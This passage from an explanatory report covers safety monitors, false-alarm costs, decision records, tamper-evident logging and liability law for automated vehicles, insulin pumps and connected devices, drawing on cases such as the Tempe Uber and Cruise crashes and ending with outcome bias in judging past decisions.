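- The following car travels 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m during the response time.
- Accelerating during that time adds ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 m.
- The car is now moving at 16 m/s and needs 16² / (2 × 4) = 32 m to stop.
- The lead car travels 15² / (2 × 8) = 14.1 m while it brakes, which reduces the gap needed.

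The minimum distance is therefore about 25.7 m, or 1.7 seconds of travel at 15 m/s. If the gap falls below this, for example because another driver cuts in, then after the response time the following car must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 25.7 m |
| An onboard check adds 0.1 s to the response time | 28.1 m |
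| The response takes 2 s because the car waits for an outside answer | 65.1 m |
| The following car guarantees braking of 8 m/s² instead of 4 | 9.7 m |
| The lead car hits an obstacle and stops dead | 39.8 m |

A manufacturer that wants its cars to fit into dense traffic has a reason to choose the fourth row, but a car on a wet road may not be able to brake at 8 m/s². An outside approver can question that number before release, and the onboard monitor can then apply the approved value many times a second. This division of work is more useful than asking the approver to judge a general promise to keep a safe distance.

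The last row shows a case the rule does not cover. RSS guarantees safety only if the lead car brakes no harder than 8 m/s², and a car that hits a fallen tree can stop much faster. With a gap of 25.7 m, the following car would have to brake at more than 7 m/s² to avoid hitting the lead car, although it was guaranteed to brake at only 4 m/s².

### Tests of onboard monitors

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a monitor that resembles Simplex. A learned model proposes a path for the car, while separate software uses sensor data to detect what is around it. A rule-based checker then scores the path for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, lane keeping and progress. If no proposed path passes, a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and text) selects a manoeuvre such as braking, creeping forward, passing or reversing. The checker must also approve the resulting path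 before the car follows it.

The researchers tested the monitor on Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes that includes unusual situations. All three driving models completed more routes with it, and collisions with pedestrians and animals nearly disappeared. In some cases, however, the car avoided a collision and then remained stopped because the system found no acceptable manoeuvre. On a real street, such stops could cause the kind of obstruction that firefighters faced in San Francisco. In a second simulated test, the monitor again improved success but made the ride less comfortable.

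The recovery process is more flexible than Simplex's simple controller but harder to verify. Its safety depends on the rule-based checker rejecting every dangerous manoeuvre that the vision-language model selects. Such models can take seconds to produce an output, so the car also needs a simple action, like braking, in the meantime.

Monitors have to be fast. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares their response times with the pace of a driving model that produces ten plans a second, which leaves 0.1 seconds to check each plan. The monitor in *ProbGuard* (2025) took about 0.1 seconds in driving tests. *ProbGuard* suggests that this delay would matter little if the monitor ran only once every 0.5 to 1 second. But a hazard that appeared just after a check could then go unexamined for up to a second, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 15 m.

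### The harm done by needless interventions

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) states that a good monitor makes the system safer without making it less available, so it should intervene only when necessary. Needless braking can injure people. Suppose a monitor mistakes a plastic bag for a child and brakes a car at 7 m/s² from 15 m/s, while another car follows 10 m behind at the same speed. If the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard, they would need a 15 m gap to avoid a collision, so they hit the first car.

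False-alarm rates depend strongly on the monitor's settings. *ProbGuard* estimates the probability that the car will stay safe and intervenes when the estimate falls below a threshold. On safe simulated runs, it raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, wrongly flagged 75% of the runs at 0.5, and flagged all of them at 0.7. A detection rate for such a monitor therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

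Companies should report a monitor's interventions per hour or per mile, since those are what passengers and following drivers experience. A low percentage of frames with false alarms can still mean frequent interventions. *LSRE* (2025) tested a monitor during 30 minutes of normal simulated driving and found false alarms in 8.29% of frames, which fell to 0.98% with a filter that takes earlier frames into account. At that lower rate, a monitor that checked ten frames a second would still flag about 350 frames an hour. Even if each false alarm lasted ten frames, the car would face about 35 needless interventions an hour.

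Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate how many false alarms a monitor can afford. They studied simulated robot arms that could stop a failing attempt, reset and try again. A simplified version of their break-even rule is

**f\* = p / (1 − p) × d · S / C**

Here f\* is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate on attempts that would have succeeded, p is the share of attempts that fail, and d is the share of failures the monitor catches. S is the saving from stopping a failing attempt early, and C is the loss from stopping a good one. Suppose 10% of attempts fail, the monitor catches every failure and saves three minutes each time, and a needless reset wastes twelve minutes. Then f\* is (0.1 / 0.9) × (3 / 12), or about 2.8% of good attempts.

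In the main simulations, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate was only 2.0% to 3.3%, even for an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately. The real monitors passed 61 of 75 assessments based on conventional measures of accuracy and timing. But when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the losses from using a monitor with those from never intervening, using the monitor was not better in any of the 15 comparisons.

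The comparison with doing nothing also applies to cars, but these percentages do not, because the robots' failures only wasted time, whereas a monitor that prevents a death can justify many needless stops. Another finding that applies to cars is that an alarm is only as useful as the action that follows it. In one set of tests, 14 of 66 failed attempts included a point from which the robot had a reasonable chance of success if it just continued. Adding a scripted recovery move raised this number to 34.

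### A one-second delay in Tempe

Waiting for more evidence can reduce false alarms, but uses up time the car may need. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence:

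| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system first detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 s to 1.5 s | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and other. |
| 1.2 s | The system recognised that a collision was imminent, and a one-second delay began. |
| 0.2 s | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car. |
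| 0 s | The car hit the woman at 39 mph. |

Uber had built in the delay because it was concerned about false alarms. The system held back its planned braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over, but she had been looking at her phone. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system was designed only to give an alert and slow the vehicle gradually.

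A rough calculation shows how much the delay increased the impact speed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 43 mph (19.2 m/s), roughly 22 m from the woman. Braking at 7 m/s² would not have stopped it in that distance, but would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, or somewhat more because brakes take time to reach full force. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive a collision at that speed than at 39 mph.

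The system had already lost time before the delay began. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded its record of the object's previous movements, so it could not properly predict that the woman would cross the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Shoker and colleagues, using slightly earlier estimates of the times, argue that the system spent too long trying to be precise. Their explanation fits the sequence well, since the car could have slowed down without knowing whether the object was a bicycle.

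The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's computer was driving. According to the NTSB report, Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had reasons to avoid running two braking systems together, since they can conflict, but it switched off a separate safety check without adding an adequate replacement.

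The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators contributed. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was responsible for watching the road, but Uber relied mainly on her, though she was distracted, to prevent a crash during the second when its own system withheld braking.

### When the monitor is blind too

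A monitor cannot react to what its sensors miss. Shoker and colleagues summarise a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system drove under a lorry trailer crossing its path. Tesla explained that the camera had failed to distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky, and that the radar software had filtered it out as an overhead road sign to prevent false braking. The car's several layers of protection all depended on these two sensors, and neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking responded.

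Designers must also decide what happens when sensors disagree. Suppose a camera misses 1% of obstacles and a radar independently misses 5%. A monitor that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses 0.05% of them (0.01 × 0.05), while one that requires both to agree misses almost 6%. Requiring agreement is attractive because it reduces needless braking, for the reasons given above. A compromise is to slow gently when only one sensor reports an obstacle and brake hard when both do, as long as the gentle braking starts early enough to be useful.

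The figure of 0.05% is also optimistic, because heavy rain or a damaged bumper can affect both sensors at once. The separate detection software in *AutoAgent0* can help when the driving model misreads clear data, but not when every sensor misses the obstacle. Test engineers should cover, disconnect and interfere with each sensor in turn and check whether the monitor still acts.

### Insulin pumps and deadlines of minutes

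A medical device can combine all these kinds of control. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must take it. Too little insulin causes harm over hours and years, while too much can make a person lose consciousness. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes and software adjusts a pump. The software may make 288 decisions a day, many while the wearer is asleep, so neither the wearer nor a doctor can approve each one.

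| Decision | Time available | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce or stop background insulin when glucose is falling | Minutes | The pump |
| Give a small extra dose when glucose is high | Perhaps half an hour | The pump, within fixed limits |
| Give the dose for a meal | The minutes before eating | The wearer enters the meal and confirms the dose |
| Change the settings used to calculate doses | Days | The wearer and clinician |

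The first two rows treat adding and withholding insulin differently because nobody can take insulin back out of the body. Control-IQ, software from the pump company Tandem, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It stops background insulin if it predicts a level below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low glucose. If it predicts a level above 180 mg/dL, it can give an automatic correction, but only 60% of the calculated dose and at most once an hour. Regulators review such limits before the product goes on sale, and clinicians help set the personal values used in the calculation.

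The 60% limit partly protects against a faulty sensor. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a wearer's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the software's target is 110. If it predicts 200, the full correction is 1.8 units and the automatic dose is about 1.1. If the true level is 120, the automatic dose would lower it to about 66, which is slightly low, while the full correction would lower it to 30, which is a medical emergency. The pump's low-glucose protection relies on the same faulty sensor, so a wearer whose symptoms do not match the display should check with a finger-prick test.

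Meals are different because the wearer knows about them before the sensor can detect a rise in glucose. Injected insulin takes an hour or more to have its greatest effect, so a pump that waits for that rise acts too late. Asking the wearer to enter the meal and confirm the dose gives the pump the information in time to use it. But the wearer can also approve a mistake. In 2023, Insulet warned that its Omnipod 5 phone app could ignore a decimal point typed as the first character, turning a dose of .2 units into 2. Wearers could catch the error on the confirmation screen, and a low maximum dose would have protected those who missed it.

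The trial evidence for these systems is much stronger than for the driving monitors, because researchers have compared them with other treatment in people's daily lives. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (2025), Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues followed 319 people with type 2 diabetes who used insulin. After 13 weeks, time in the target glucose range had risen from 48% to 64% in the group using Control-IQ+. It went from 51% to 52% in the comparison group, which continued its usual insulin delivery and also wore glucose sensors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day, and low glucose was rare in both groups.

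Many people in the comparison group injected their insulin, so the trial measured the benefit of the whole system, including the pump, rather than the benefit of automatic decisions alone. It was also too short and too small to provide much evidence about rare failures. An earlier six-month trial of Control-IQ in type 1 diabetes (2019) isolated the software's contribution better because its comparison group also used pumps and sensors. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the software and stayed at 59% without it.

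Researchers have also tested how much the wearer needs to confirm. In a 2022 trial of 326 people with type 1 diabetes, those using a "bionic pancreas" did not count carbohydrates but only told the device whether a meal was of its usual size, larger or smaller. Over 13 weeks, their average HbA1c, a blood measure of glucose over recent months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3%, while that of the group receiving standard care stayed at 7.7%. The trial did not compare the simpler meal question with full carbohydrate counting on the same device, so it cannot show whether counting would have controlled glucose better. It does show that a device can improve on usual care with much less input from its wearer, provided that the wearer gives it before the meal.

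## Recording enough to reconstruct a decision

Suppose someone who uses an automated insulin pump wakes at night with dangerously low glucose. The sensor may have read too high, the software may have miscalculated a correction, or the wearer may have confirmed the wrong dose at supper. The pump's readings and settings will have changed by the next day, so whether a reviewer can find the cause depends on what the pump stored at the time.

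### What a decision record holds

A decision record stores the inputs, software version, options, checks and action for one decision. The example below is for the chlorine pump at the invented waterworks. On the afternoon of the storm, an operator approved a higher dose, but the water flow dropped before the pump could apply it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision number | 2217, following 2216 |
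| Input: flow | 200 m³ an hour, from flow meter 2 at 14:00:00, clock accurate to 2 seconds |
| Input: cloudiness | Above the storm threshold, from upstream sensor 1 at 13:58:30, raw reading attached |
| Software | Controller 4.2, prediction model 11, rule set 17 |
| Options considered | Keep 200 g of chlorine an hour, raise to 250, raise to 300 |
| Proposal and confidence | Raise to 300 g an hour, 91% |
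| Rule check | 14:01, sent to an operator because the change exceeds 0.1 mg per litre |
| Reviewer's answer | Operator 7 approved at 14:12, valid until 14:25 if the flow is at least 150 m³ an hour |
| What the reviewer saw | Screen layout 3, including the downstream chlorine reading |
| Final check | Failed at 14:20, flow 120 m³ an hour |
| Action | No change, pump setting read back as 200 g an hour |
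| Effect | Calculated dose 1.7 mg per litre. No downstream reading from 14:20 to 14:35, sensor offline |

If the record omitted the final check, an investigator would find an approved increase that never happened and might suspect a stuck pump. The list of options shows whether the controller evaluated a smaller increase. The rule set needs its own version number because engineers can update it separately.

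The cloudiness entry includes the raw reading because "storm" is an interpretation. *From Signals to Events* (Tratnjek, Bule and Polančič, 2026) points out that a sensor reading becomes an entry in an event log only after a rule, threshold or classifier has transformed it, and that this step can discard context. If the waterworks stored only "storm", nobody could later check whether the threshold was set too low.

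The last line marks missing data as missing. A blank could mean that the sensor failed, that nobody designed the system to store the value, or that someone deleted it. A different person may be responsible in each case, so the software should record the reason for a gap as soon as it can. A device that loses power can do this when it restarts.

### Tracing a decision through several companies

The pump's record is enough only if all the relevant data came from the waterworks. When data passes between companies, the decision provenance that Norval and colleagues propose requires each company to record what it received and from whom, what it did with the data, and where it sent the result. An investigator can then trace an event back to its causes, or trace a fault forward to everything it affected.

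In the paper's example of a smart-city accident, the investigator has to trace data both backwards and forwards. The investigator works backwards from the dim street, through the lighting contractor's logs, to the mapping service, CloudMap, and then to a temporary software update that had corrupted CloudMap's traffic data. Working forwards from CloudMap's access logs, the investigator then finds that EmergenSolutions, which positions the city's ambulances, had retrieved the same wrong data. Its system had classed the area as low-risk and sent an ambulance away shortly before the accident, so the injured pedestrian waited a long time for help.

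EmergenSolutions had tried to protect itself by combining CloudMap, reports from CarNet's cars, and past emergency calls, but all three were misleading that evening. The cars reported few people on the street, perhaps because their recognition model worked badly in the dark. Staff should have adjusted the past call data for a nearby sporting event, but they had not followed that procedure for several weeks. Norval and colleagues want companies to record their working procedures as well as their data flows, because a log of data flows alone would not reveal this last failure.

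Provenance records do not have to contain all the data. According to Norval and colleagues, even a basic record of how data moved between companies can show an investigator where to look, for example that one company used another's prediction service and passed the result to a third. The companies must still agree to keep records that might be used against them. CarNet's suppliers agreed to this in their contracts before the accident, when none of them yet had anything to hide.

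### The Internet of Explainable Things

Georgiades (2026), in *IoXT*, turns similar ideas into requirements for connected devices. His "No Orphan Actuation" rule requires every consequential physical action to be traceable to the decision that authorised it and the sensor data behind that decision. If any part of the trail is missing, the system must explicitly mark the action as degraded or non-conformant.

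He measures completeness by dividing the number of links an auditor can verify by the number required. Suppose closing a valve requires six links, from the sensor reading to the motor command, and a network gateway has dropped one identifier. Completeness is then 5/6, or 83%, and the closure counts as an orphan. If this happens to 6 of 200 critical actions, the orphan rate is 3%. Engineers must also be able to follow the trail forwards, so that when they discover a faulty sensor they can list every action it may have influenced.

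In an August 2026 preprint, Georgiades gives definitions, a sample record and a list of checks for a future standard, but reports no implementation or test. He describes the "IoXT Certified" label as a proposal, and leaves to later research how much storage, bandwidth and battery power the scheme would use.

The orphan rule is still useful as a design check, because anyone can pick an actuation and try to trace it. The completeness score is less reliable, because it counts every link equally and a manufacturer can score 100% with poor records by writing a short list of required links. Georgiades also cautions that a trail connecting a sensor to an action does not prove that the sensor caused the outcome.

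### Black boxes for cars and robots

Cars already carry recorders, but these were designed for different purposes. An event data recorder, or crash recorder, stores measurements such as speed, throttle, braking and acceleration around a collision. According to *Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), some record continuously until a crash stops them, while others start when the car slows suddenly. A data storage system for automated driving keeps a continuous record of whether the system or the driver was in control. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that in cars that can drive themselves, a crash recorder does little to settle responsibility without this second device.

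The fatal Uber crash in Tempe shows what each kind of record can contribute:

| Record | What it could show about Tempe |
|---|---|
| Crash recorder | The car was travelling at about 40 mph and barely slowed before impact |
| Automated-driving recorder | The automated system was driving |
| Decision record | The system kept reclassifying the woman and then held back braking for one second |

Only the decision record explains why the car did not brake. A recorder triggered by a crash would have stored nothing when a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin without hitting anything. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that the NTSB called for better recording requirements for automated driving after a 2018 Tesla crash. The paper also questions whether existing recorders store enough for crash investigations.

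Most robots have no equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for one, modelled on the aircraft device, for robots designed to interact with people. In the paper's sample record, a wheeled robot stores its two wheel angles, eight infrared readings and a decision code with the reason "obstacle detected". An investigator can compare that reason with the infrared readings, which are higher on two of the sensors. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, which prevents the recorder from interfering with the robot's behaviour.

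The draft's only compulsory operational fields are the robot's clock time and a checksum, so a recorder could comply without storing any decisions. The draft also allows just one record describing the robot and its version, so after a software update an investigator might not know which version produced the older entries. This was a first draft that invited comments, and both problems would be easy to fix.

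Other researchers want black boxes in more kinds of machine. *Time for Black-Box Recorders in Vehicles and Robots?* (McKendrick, 2022) describes a proposal by Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues for independent audits of highly automated systems. The proposal combines risk assessment before use, an audit trail during use, and checks that the system follows local rules. McKendrick's examples include a drone that cuts a power line, a runaway robot mower, and medical devices that use AI.

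### How much to store, and for how long

Winfield and colleagues suggest storing motor and sensor readings every two seconds and a camera picture every ten. Their example picture takes 307,200 bytes. A robot that runs all day would store 8,640 pictures, or about 2.7 GB. The draft writes pictures as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters for each byte, so the actual total is about 5.3 GB. If each set of sensor readings takes roughly 300 bytes, a 32 GB memory card would fill up as follows:

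| Data | Per day | Time to fill 32 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and motor readings every 2 seconds | 13 MB | More than 6 years |
| Pictures every 10 seconds | 5.3 GB | 6 days |

The readings take up so little space that designers could store them more often. A two-second interval would have produced about three entries for the last 5.6 seconds before the Tempe crash, and could have missed the one-second delay. Ten readings a second would take 260 MB a day, a small fraction of the space that pictures take.

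When their memory fills up, many recorders stop, which discards the newest data, while others overwrite the oldest, according to *The Smart Black Box* (2019). Winfield and colleagues choose overwriting. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that an aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's crash recorder as little as 30 seconds. Those periods work because a crash is obvious at once. A grower may not notice that a controller has been overdosing a field until the leaves turn yellow three weeks later. By then, a recorder that keeps 25 hours of data has overwritten everything relevant.

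The retention period should therefore be longer than harm usually takes to become visible. *The Smart Black Box* proposes deciding what to keep by the data's value as well as its age. A simple version for the robot would keep small readings for years and pictures for six days, but save pictures from around the time of any collision, emergency stop or complaint. The device should also send copies of important records elsewhere, because a crash or fire can destroy the recorder along with the machine.

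### Clocks that disagree

Reconstructing a decision often depends on knowing which of two events came first, and clock errors can make the logged order wrong. Suppose the dosing pump logs its final flow check at 14:20:00 and the flow meter logs a sudden drop at 14:20:03. If each clock can be wrong by two seconds, the check may have happened at 14:20:02 and the drop at 14:20:01, in which case the check should have caught the drop.

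Winfield and colleagues therefore store the robot's time alongside the recorder's. Georgiades's sample record includes the clock's uncertainty, and his method flags a link only if the cause is timestamped later than its effect by more than the allowed error. Devices should synchronise their clocks regularly and record each correction. Numbering the entries preserves their order within one device even when its clock jumps. An investigator should claim an order for entries from different devices only when the gap between their timestamps is larger than the two clocks' combined error.

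### Making changes visible

Someone who might be blamed for an accident has a reason to alter the log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a program computes from data, and changing even one character of the data changes the code. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, so anyone who edits entry 40 also has to recompute every later hash.

A person who controls the whole log can do that, so the latest hash has to be stored where that person cannot change it. The device can also authenticate each entry with a secret key, derive the next key from that key and erase the old one, a method Schneier and Kelsey introduced in 1999. An intruder who takes over the device at 15:00 then cannot forge the entries from 14:00.

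Checking a long chain is slow because a verifier has to work through it in order. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026), in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, used a tree of 10,000 entries. Checking one entry needs about 14 other hashes, or 1 KB of data. Their program detected every altered entry, whether they had changed 1% of the log or half of it. The mathematics predicts this result if the root is safe, so the test mainly shows that the program works. An earlier version counted each detected change twice and reported accuracy above 100%. They ran the program on a workstation with synthetic logs and have not yet shown that it suits a small sensor.

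Koisser and Sadeghi (2023), in *Accountability of Things*, add an outside "log notary". It works as follows:

1. The device sends the notary the hash and time of each entry, but keeps the entry itself.
2. Every hour, the notary builds a tree from the hashes and publishes its root.
3. A second device involved in the event can ask for a receipt proving that the first device logged it.
4. An investigator later recomputes the tree from the device's log and compares the roots.

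The notary also keeps extra data that locates any change to within a fraction of a second. This data takes up about 8 KB an hour for each device, or 70 MB a year, however many events the device logs. The scheme works over an unreliable connection and needs clocks to agree only to within seconds. In the smart-city case, a receipt would let the lighting contractor prove that CloudMap had reported an empty road, even if CloudMap later deleted its log.

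Tamper evidence protects only what the device wrote. If a flow meter reads too low, the chain preserves the wrong reading. The checksum in Winfield and colleagues' draft gives even less protection because it uses a non-cryptographic hash. It can reveal accidental damage, but someone who edits a record can compute a new checksum.

### When a full record is surveillance

A log detailed enough to reconstruct every decision in a home also contains information about the people living there. The water valve's history shows when they shower and when they are away. *Demonstrably Doing Accountability in the Internet of Things* (Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree, 2018) gives the example of bathroom scales that detect rapid weight loss, which could reveal an illness to an insurer. Visitors and children also appear in such records, although they did not buy the device or agree to its terms.

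Where the GDPR applies, people have the right to see their data and, in many circumstances, to have it erased. The right to erasure has an exception for data needed for legal claims, but it would be hard to justify keeping records of every shower for years in case a burst pipe leads to a claim.

*Building accountability into the Internet of Things* (Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues, 2018) proposes the IoT Databox, a small computer that collects readings from a household's devices and keeps them in the home. Companies supply apps that run on the box, and only the results leave it. An insurer's app might use electricity readings to calculate how often a house is empty, then send the insurer only a single score. Before installing an app, the resident sees what data it requests and can refuse access to particular sources. The box logs every query, outgoing transfer and command to a device, so a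 resident can find out why, for example, the radiators went to maximum at 3 am.

This design answers much of the privacy objection, but Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Device makers have to let the box access their data, and a company with several apps could combine the results into a detailed profile. The researchers present the Databox as a model that works "in principle" and do not report a trial in an accident investigation.

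Local storage also leaves the evidence with someone who may have a stake in the dispute. A resident who overrode the water valve before a flood could delete the log. The Databox can require everyone who shares a data source to agree to its deletion, but that does not help if they all want to delete it. Combining the Databox with a log notary would be better, since the notary could reveal that entries were missing without having read them. The device would need to add a random value to each entry before computing the hash, or the notary could guess short entries such as "door opened" and check the guesses against the hashes. It would also need to send hashes at regular intervals, including dummy ones, because the times at which hashes were sent could show when people are at home.

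### Who holds the evidence

More often, the manufacturer holds the log, and its own integrity checks are of little use when it is a party to the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about cloud providers and software agents. The manufacturer can also withhold a record without altering it, as the robotaxi company Cruise did in 2023.

On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). The car's records were good enough for engineers from the consultancy Exponent to work out later why it had done so. The car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to move out of traffic.

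When Cruise's staff met regulators the next day, many of the staff already knew about the dragging. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, they played or tried to play the full video but did not describe what happened after the first stop. A poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it. Cruise's first written reports to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, also left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate criminal case that year, it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

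A hash chain would not have prevented this, because the problem was what Cruise told the regulators, not a change to the video. A stronger arrangement would have the car automatically deposit a sealed copy of its records with an outside body after any collision and let a regulator open it without asking the company. The regulator would also need staff who can interpret the data, or it would still depend on the company to point out the important seconds.

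### Duties to log and disclose

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and significant changes to the system, and help monitor it in use. The article lists detailed fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

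These duties start on the same postponed dates as the human-oversight duties in Article 14, and likewise do not apply directly to cars.

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies in the United States to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, including those that kill someone or involve a pedestrian, and lets them report minor ones monthly. NHTSA has amended the order three times, so companies need to check the current text. The order requires a report about the crash but not the decision records behind it, and it would not cover an incident like the one in Austin, which did not involve a crash.

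The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a way to obtain the records. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the previous rules. The directive treats software as a product and covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not damage to property used only for business. So a neighbour who fell ill from contaminated water could claim under it, but a farmer could not claim for a ruined crop.

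A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a large volume of sensor data. The manufacturer can also ask the claimant for evidence, so a Databox owner may have to hand over records.

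The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The directive's recitals extend the safety-requirement case to products that lack a legally required logging function. Courts can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

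The disclosure duty covers evidence the manufacturer has, so it is less clear what happens if it lawfully deleted its logs after six months. Deleting them that early is still risky, because an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and a manufacturer without records may be unable to show that its valve or pump worked properly.

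## Judging whether a single past decision was sound

With a good record, an investigator can find out what a device did and what data it used. That does not settle whether the decision was sound, because sound decisions can end badly and unsound ones can end well. Suppose a driverless car reaches a junction where the traffic lights have failed:

| | Nobody gets hurt | Somebody gets hurt |
|---|---|---|
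| Sound decision | The car stops, checks every approach and crosses when all are clear. | The car does the same, but a speeding driver without headlights comes out of a side street and hits it. |
| Unsound decision | The car crosses without checking, and the street happens to be empty. | The car crosses without checking and hits a cyclist. |

An unsound decision that ends well is easy to miss because nobody complains, and the car will cross the next junction in the same way. Engineers may also mistake a sound decision for an unsound one because it ended badly. After the crash with the speeding driver, for example, they might make the cars wait longer at every dark junction, which could block more ambulances without preventing many collisions.

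### How the result distorts the judgement

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people can judge a decision separately from its result. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case involved a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions.

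Across all matching pairs of cases, students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher 9% of the time. The true effect may be larger, because each student saw both versions and many remembered their earlier answers.

Students might suspect that a doctor knew more than the description mentioned, so the third experiment used bets that depended on a fair roulette wheel. Forty students rated the decisions on a scale from −30 to 30. When a man gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, they rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, the bet's result still affected their rating, which was 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

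In the fifth experiment, 111 students on a course about decision-making imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, and that each would get $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, since the first draw is evidence about the mix. But when the classmate won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

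The participants were students reading short descriptions, and professional investigators who spend months on a case may do better. However, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 692 people online and again found that results affected the ratings (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

Knowing about the bias does not remove it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether they should have taken the results into account. Seven said no. Four of the eight also said that they had not done so, but the ratings of all four showed the bias. This is a problem for guidance such as that of the Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019), which advises staff reviewing cases to consider what people knew at the time. The advice is right, but it asks reviewers to ignore something they already know. Assessors should instead make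 their first judgement without knowing the result:

1. Somebody who will not judge the case prepares a file that ends at the moment of the decision.
2. That person mixes it with files on similar decisions that ended well, because a file prepared only after accidents would reveal that there had been one.
3. Each assessor separately writes down whether the decision was sound, the reasons, and the chance of harm as it appeared at the time.
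4. The assessors then learn the result. They may change their judgement, but only by naming a fact about the decision that they had missed.

The last step matters because, as Baron and Hershey point out, a reviewer who does not know everything the decision maker knew can reasonably treat the outcome as evidence. Suppose a farm controller's file shows a normal flow reading, but the field flooded. The flood suggests that the meter was wrong, so the reviewer should check whether the controller had received any sign of the fault.

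After a widely reported crash, nearly all assessors will know the result. An investigator can still ask them to judge recordings of similar situations from other places and then compare their answers with what the device did.

### From the record to a judgement

Investigators should first judge the decision against the values the device had at the time, including any that were wrong. If the flow meter at the invented waterworks read 200 m³ an hour when the true flow was 150, the controller's dose has to make sense for 200. This shows whether the action followed from the inputs. Used alone, this test can excuse too much, because a controller with only one meter could never be faulted for relying on it.

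Investigators therefore also ask what information the system should have used. A fair test is whether the information was available before the deadline at reasonable cost, and whether a competent designer would have seen that it mattered. If a second meter read 150 and the controller never compared the two readings, the decision was unsound even though the calculation was correct. If the waterworks had no second meter, the fault may lie with whoever designed the plant.

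Hindsight can distort this step. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 study by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in which people who knew how an event had ended judged that ending more probable than people who did not know. A warning sign also stands out once somebody knows what followed. Investigators can check how often it appears in an ordinary week. If the two meters disagree 50 times a week because of air bubbles, ignoring one disagreement was not obviously careless.

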